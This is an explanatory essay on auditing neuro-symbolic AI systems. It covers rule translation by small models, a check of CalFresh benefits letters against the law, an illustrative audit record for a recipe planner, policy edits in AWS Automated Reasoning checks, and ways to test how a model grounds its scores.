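Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, built a prototype for models that run on a laptop. It solves ordering puzzles and keeps a separate record of each stage. First, the model translates the text into typed rules, such as "every data task comes before every model task", and attaches the passage that supports each one. Then a program applies the rules to the named items, so if "ingest" is a data task and "train" is a model task, "ingest" comes before "train". This stage, which logicians call grounding, uses no model judgement. Finally, a solver searches for an order that satisfies all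 the rules.

With these records, a reader can tell whether a mistake came from the model's translation, the expansion of the rules or the search. Fixed code can also repair the translation, for instance when the source passage shows that the model reversed "before". On 120 puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 93% accuracy with source checks and repairs, but 28% when its translations went to the solver with little more than syntax corrections. An auditor therefore needs to see the repairs as well as the final rules.

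Ramírez and Alvarez report that "fully traceable" translations from Qwen led to the right answer 99% of the time, while the others never did. To count as fully traceable, a translation had to contain every constraint in the benchmark's answer key. An auditor of a new case wouldn't have an answer key, so they couldn't use this test to recognise a correct answer from its record.

About 99% of the constraints in translations by Gemma, another small model, had a supporting passage, but the translations contained only half of the constraints they needed, and Gemma's accuracy was 38%. A reader who checks each recorded rule against its source will find almost nothing wrong, because the problem is missing rules.

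### Checking a benefits letter against the law

People who lose a public benefit usually see only the agency's letter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a prototype that compares such letters with the law. They applied it to CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A model translates the regulations into rules with citations, and later translates the reasons in each letter. If the reasons and the decision, taken together, can't be consistent with the law, a solver returns a small set of conflicting provisions.

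In one case, a county ended a man's benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 exceeded the limit for a household of one. The solver found the county's letter consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the stated reason, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income provision.

They did the same with 50 appeal cases. The solver gave the right verdict for 90% of the cases about student status and for all cases in the other four categories. But a letter that grants benefits because income is too high contains an unusually obvious error. A more realistic test would use letters that cite an outdated limit or overlook an exception.

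The system was less exact about which provision was at fault. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed provisions and wrongly named ones, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If it always included the right provision, as the researchers suggest, a score of 0.51 would mean it named about two irrelevant provisions for each relevant one, which a benefits lawyer could still use.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that the solver checks the justification, not the decision. A letter can give a legally valid reason based on a wrong income figure, or a bad reason for a correct decision.

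### The record for one rejected cake

Systems called "auditable" keep very different records. *AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a prototype that stores the stages of a literature review, the model's outputs, and the cost and duration of each model call. That log lets someone resume an interrupted job or check a bill, but cost and duration don't help anyone judge whether a score was fair.

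Suppose the planner evaluates replacing the butter in the cake with apple sauce and baking it for five minutes longer. A full record of its decision might look like this, with invented values.

| Entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Input | the recipe, the cupboard list and all product text sent to the model |
| Predicate wording | the full prompt, including the scale from "completely unsuitable" to "perfect" |
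| Model | exact version and temperature |
| Raw scores for apple sauce | 60, 70, 70, 75, 80 (median 0.70) |
| Raw scores for longer baking | 90, 95, 95, 95, 100 (median 0.95) |
| Combination rule and plan score | Łukasiewicz, 0.65 |
| Acceptance threshold α | 0.75, set by the host |
| Rule "contains no nuts" | passed; matched to database entry "apple sauce", which has no nut tag |
| Rule "finished by five o'clock" | passed; expected finish 4.30 |
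| Input that no rule or predicate used | "made in a factory that handles nuts" |
| Outcome | rejected, 0.10 below α |

The plan was rejected for its low score, not for breaking a hard constraint. The apple sauce lowered the score by 0.30 and the longer baking lowered it by 0.05. Lowering α to 0.65 would let the plan through. Switching to the product rule or the minimum rule would not, because they give about 0.67 and 0.70, which are both below the current α. For the plan to pass at the current α, the apple sauce would need a score of 0.80. Only one of the five answers was that high, so the rejection didn't depend on a single stray answer.

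The entry for unused input is based on Amazon's list of untranslated passages. It can show the host a requirement that nobody wrote down, in this case a rule about factories.

The record doesn't show why the model gave 0.70. The host could ask the model for its reasons, but the reply would also be generated text and might not describe what produced the number. The host can learn more by changing one fact, such as the fat content, and scoring the apple sauce again. If the score stays the same, fat probably had little effect on it. This works only while the same model version is available.

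No one can tell from the record whether 0.70 is right, either. Checking it requires a baker's opinion or a test cake, just as checking the nut tag requires reading the jar's label.

Finally, the program that ran the checks must also write the record, to rule out the scope laundering that Wang and colleagues found with contracts.

### Whether people find the errors

No published study appears to have tested whether a record of graded scores, rules and thresholds helps people find more mistakes. The claim that such a record makes a planner auditable is therefore based on what the record contains, without evidence that anyone can use it.

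The closest evidence concerns rules alone. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies the rules that determine who can open which files in a cloud system. These rules are fully visible but hard to read. For example, a musician who publishes some songs by forbidding access to everything except two groups of files might struggle to confirm what the public can open.

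One tool calculates exactly which requests the rules allow, and a language model simplifies the description. A program then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one, and uses the exact one if the match is too poor. In a user study, these summaries raised accuracy in reviewing rule changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task.

The 39% is a warning against assuming that people understand a rule because they can see it. The improvement also came from showing people what the rules allow, and a planner could do something similar by listing everything in the cupboard that would pass under the current rules and α. A host could object to almond butter on that list without knowing about tags or thresholds. It is less clear whether the list would expose a wrong suitability score, because 0.70 doesn't look strange even when the score should be 0.60.

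A useful experiment would plant known errors in a set of decisions, such as a missing nut tag, an overly lenient score and a deleted rule. Some reviewers would get only the final recipes, and others would also get the full record or the list of permitted ingredients. The researchers would count the errors each group found and the correct decisions it questioned.

### Four controls that affect each other

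The owner of a planner can edit a rule, change α, reword a predicate or replace the model. Rewording a predicate or replacing the model also changes what α means, although the four controls look independent in a settings menu.

| Change | Effect on the other settings |
|---|---|
| α | none, if the scores contain no hidden constraints |
| A rule | may conflict with other rules, or leave cases that no rule decides |
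| Wording of a predicate | shifts its scores, so the same α sets a different standard |
| The model | shifts all scores, and also any facts the model supplies to the rules |

Changing α has the most predictable effect, unless the suitability prompt also mentions the allergy.

Editing a rule has exact consequences, but they are easy to misjudge. In one AWS example, one rule makes full-time staff eligible for leave and another makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. The two conflict for a full-time employee with three months' service. AWS suggests merging them into one rule that makes full-time staff with more than six months' service eligible. This removes the conflict, but it also removes the ban, so the claim that the new employee is eligible, which was meant to be false, is now neither proved nor disproved. The owner needs a second rule that explicitly excludes short service.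 A planner whose only rule allows ingredients tagged "nut-free" has the same gap, unless the checker rejects everything that no rule allows.

Rewording can move part of a rule to a place where a reviewer won't look. AWS recommends a detailed description for the variable "full-time", with instructions for the models to set it to true for 40 or more hours a week and to false for fewer. This makes translation more reliable, but the 40-hour limit is then in a description for the translating models, and someone who reads only the rules won't learn why an employee with 38 hours failed. An auditor should review descriptions and prompts as carefully as rules.

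Since June 2026, the service has also been able to propose such changes itself. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one process that finds the changes a policy needs to pass its tests and another that rewrites descriptions to reduce ambiguity. Both save work, but ambiguity warnings can decrease either because the description now captures the company's intention or because every model now makes the same wrong assumption. A policy that passes all its tests may also give different results than before in cases that no test covers.

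*SCOPE* (2026), a system that turns written policies into programs made of predicates, includes a partial safeguard. It keeps a row for every predicate call on every example, and it instructs the model that repairs the program not to make any fix that would reverse a correct verdict. The equivalent for a planner is to rerun old decisions after each edit and review every one that changed, including those that improved.

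Replacing the model is the most far-reaching change, as the version shifts in Sunkavalli's essay study showed, and it can happen without the owner doing anything. AWS lets customers freeze a numbered version of their policy, and its findings include that version for each rule cited. But the documented fields of a finding don't include the models that translated the text, so a customer can't tell from an old finding whether the same models would translate it today.

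When the wording or model changes, the owner should rescore the anchor cases and correct any shift in severity before reconsidering α, so that the record distinguishes changes in the scorer from changes in the standard.

### What a test of the grounder should cover

Rescoring the anchors tests single cases under familiar conditions. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) sets out a broader audit. It addresses the philosophical question of how symbols get their meaning, but most of its tests apply directly to a model that supplies scores.

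The auditor first declares the standard. For the cake, this means naming the bakers who set the reference scores, the kind of cake and the largest acceptable error. The auditor must also decide whether every case has to fall within that error or only 95% of them. Requiring it of every case suits a question such as "does this contain nuts?", while 95% may be enough for suitability.

The audit also separates the model's raw score from any correction applied to it. If a correction based on anchors turns a raw score of 0.50 into 0.70, the accuracy of 0.70 comes from the model and the correction together. The record should keep both numbers, because a correction fitted to one model may be wrong for the next.

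Robustness is measured at several levels of disturbance, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. An auditor could reword the apple sauce's description slightly, then heavily, then add promotional text, and plot how much the score changes each time.

Combinations of words should be tested separately from the words themselves. Quigley and Maynard built a simple grid world in which an agent interpreted each individual word accurately but failed on a combination they had withheld from it. Applying the declared rule to the agent's interpretations of the words would have given the right result, so the fault lay in how the agent combined them.

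A planner's owner can make a similar comparison with the earlier pair of substitutions, margarine for butter and apple sauce for eggs, which score 0.90 each and 0.80 together under the Łukasiewicz rule. Suppose bakers rate the resulting cake at 0.30. If the model also gives 0.30 when it scores the pair together, the error comes from the combination rule. If the model gives 0.80, its score misses the interaction too, and replacing the rule with that score wouldn't help. The owner should use pairs that weren't used to tune the prompt, since a good result on the tuning pairs may not carry over to new ones.

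The last test removes the information that the grounder should use, as Merler and colleagues did with their blank image. For the cake, the auditor could delete the fat and water content from the prompt, or swap two products' figures. If the scores barely change, the model is probably judging by the product's name, and will be least reliable for an unfamiliar spread whose name gives little indication of how it bakes.
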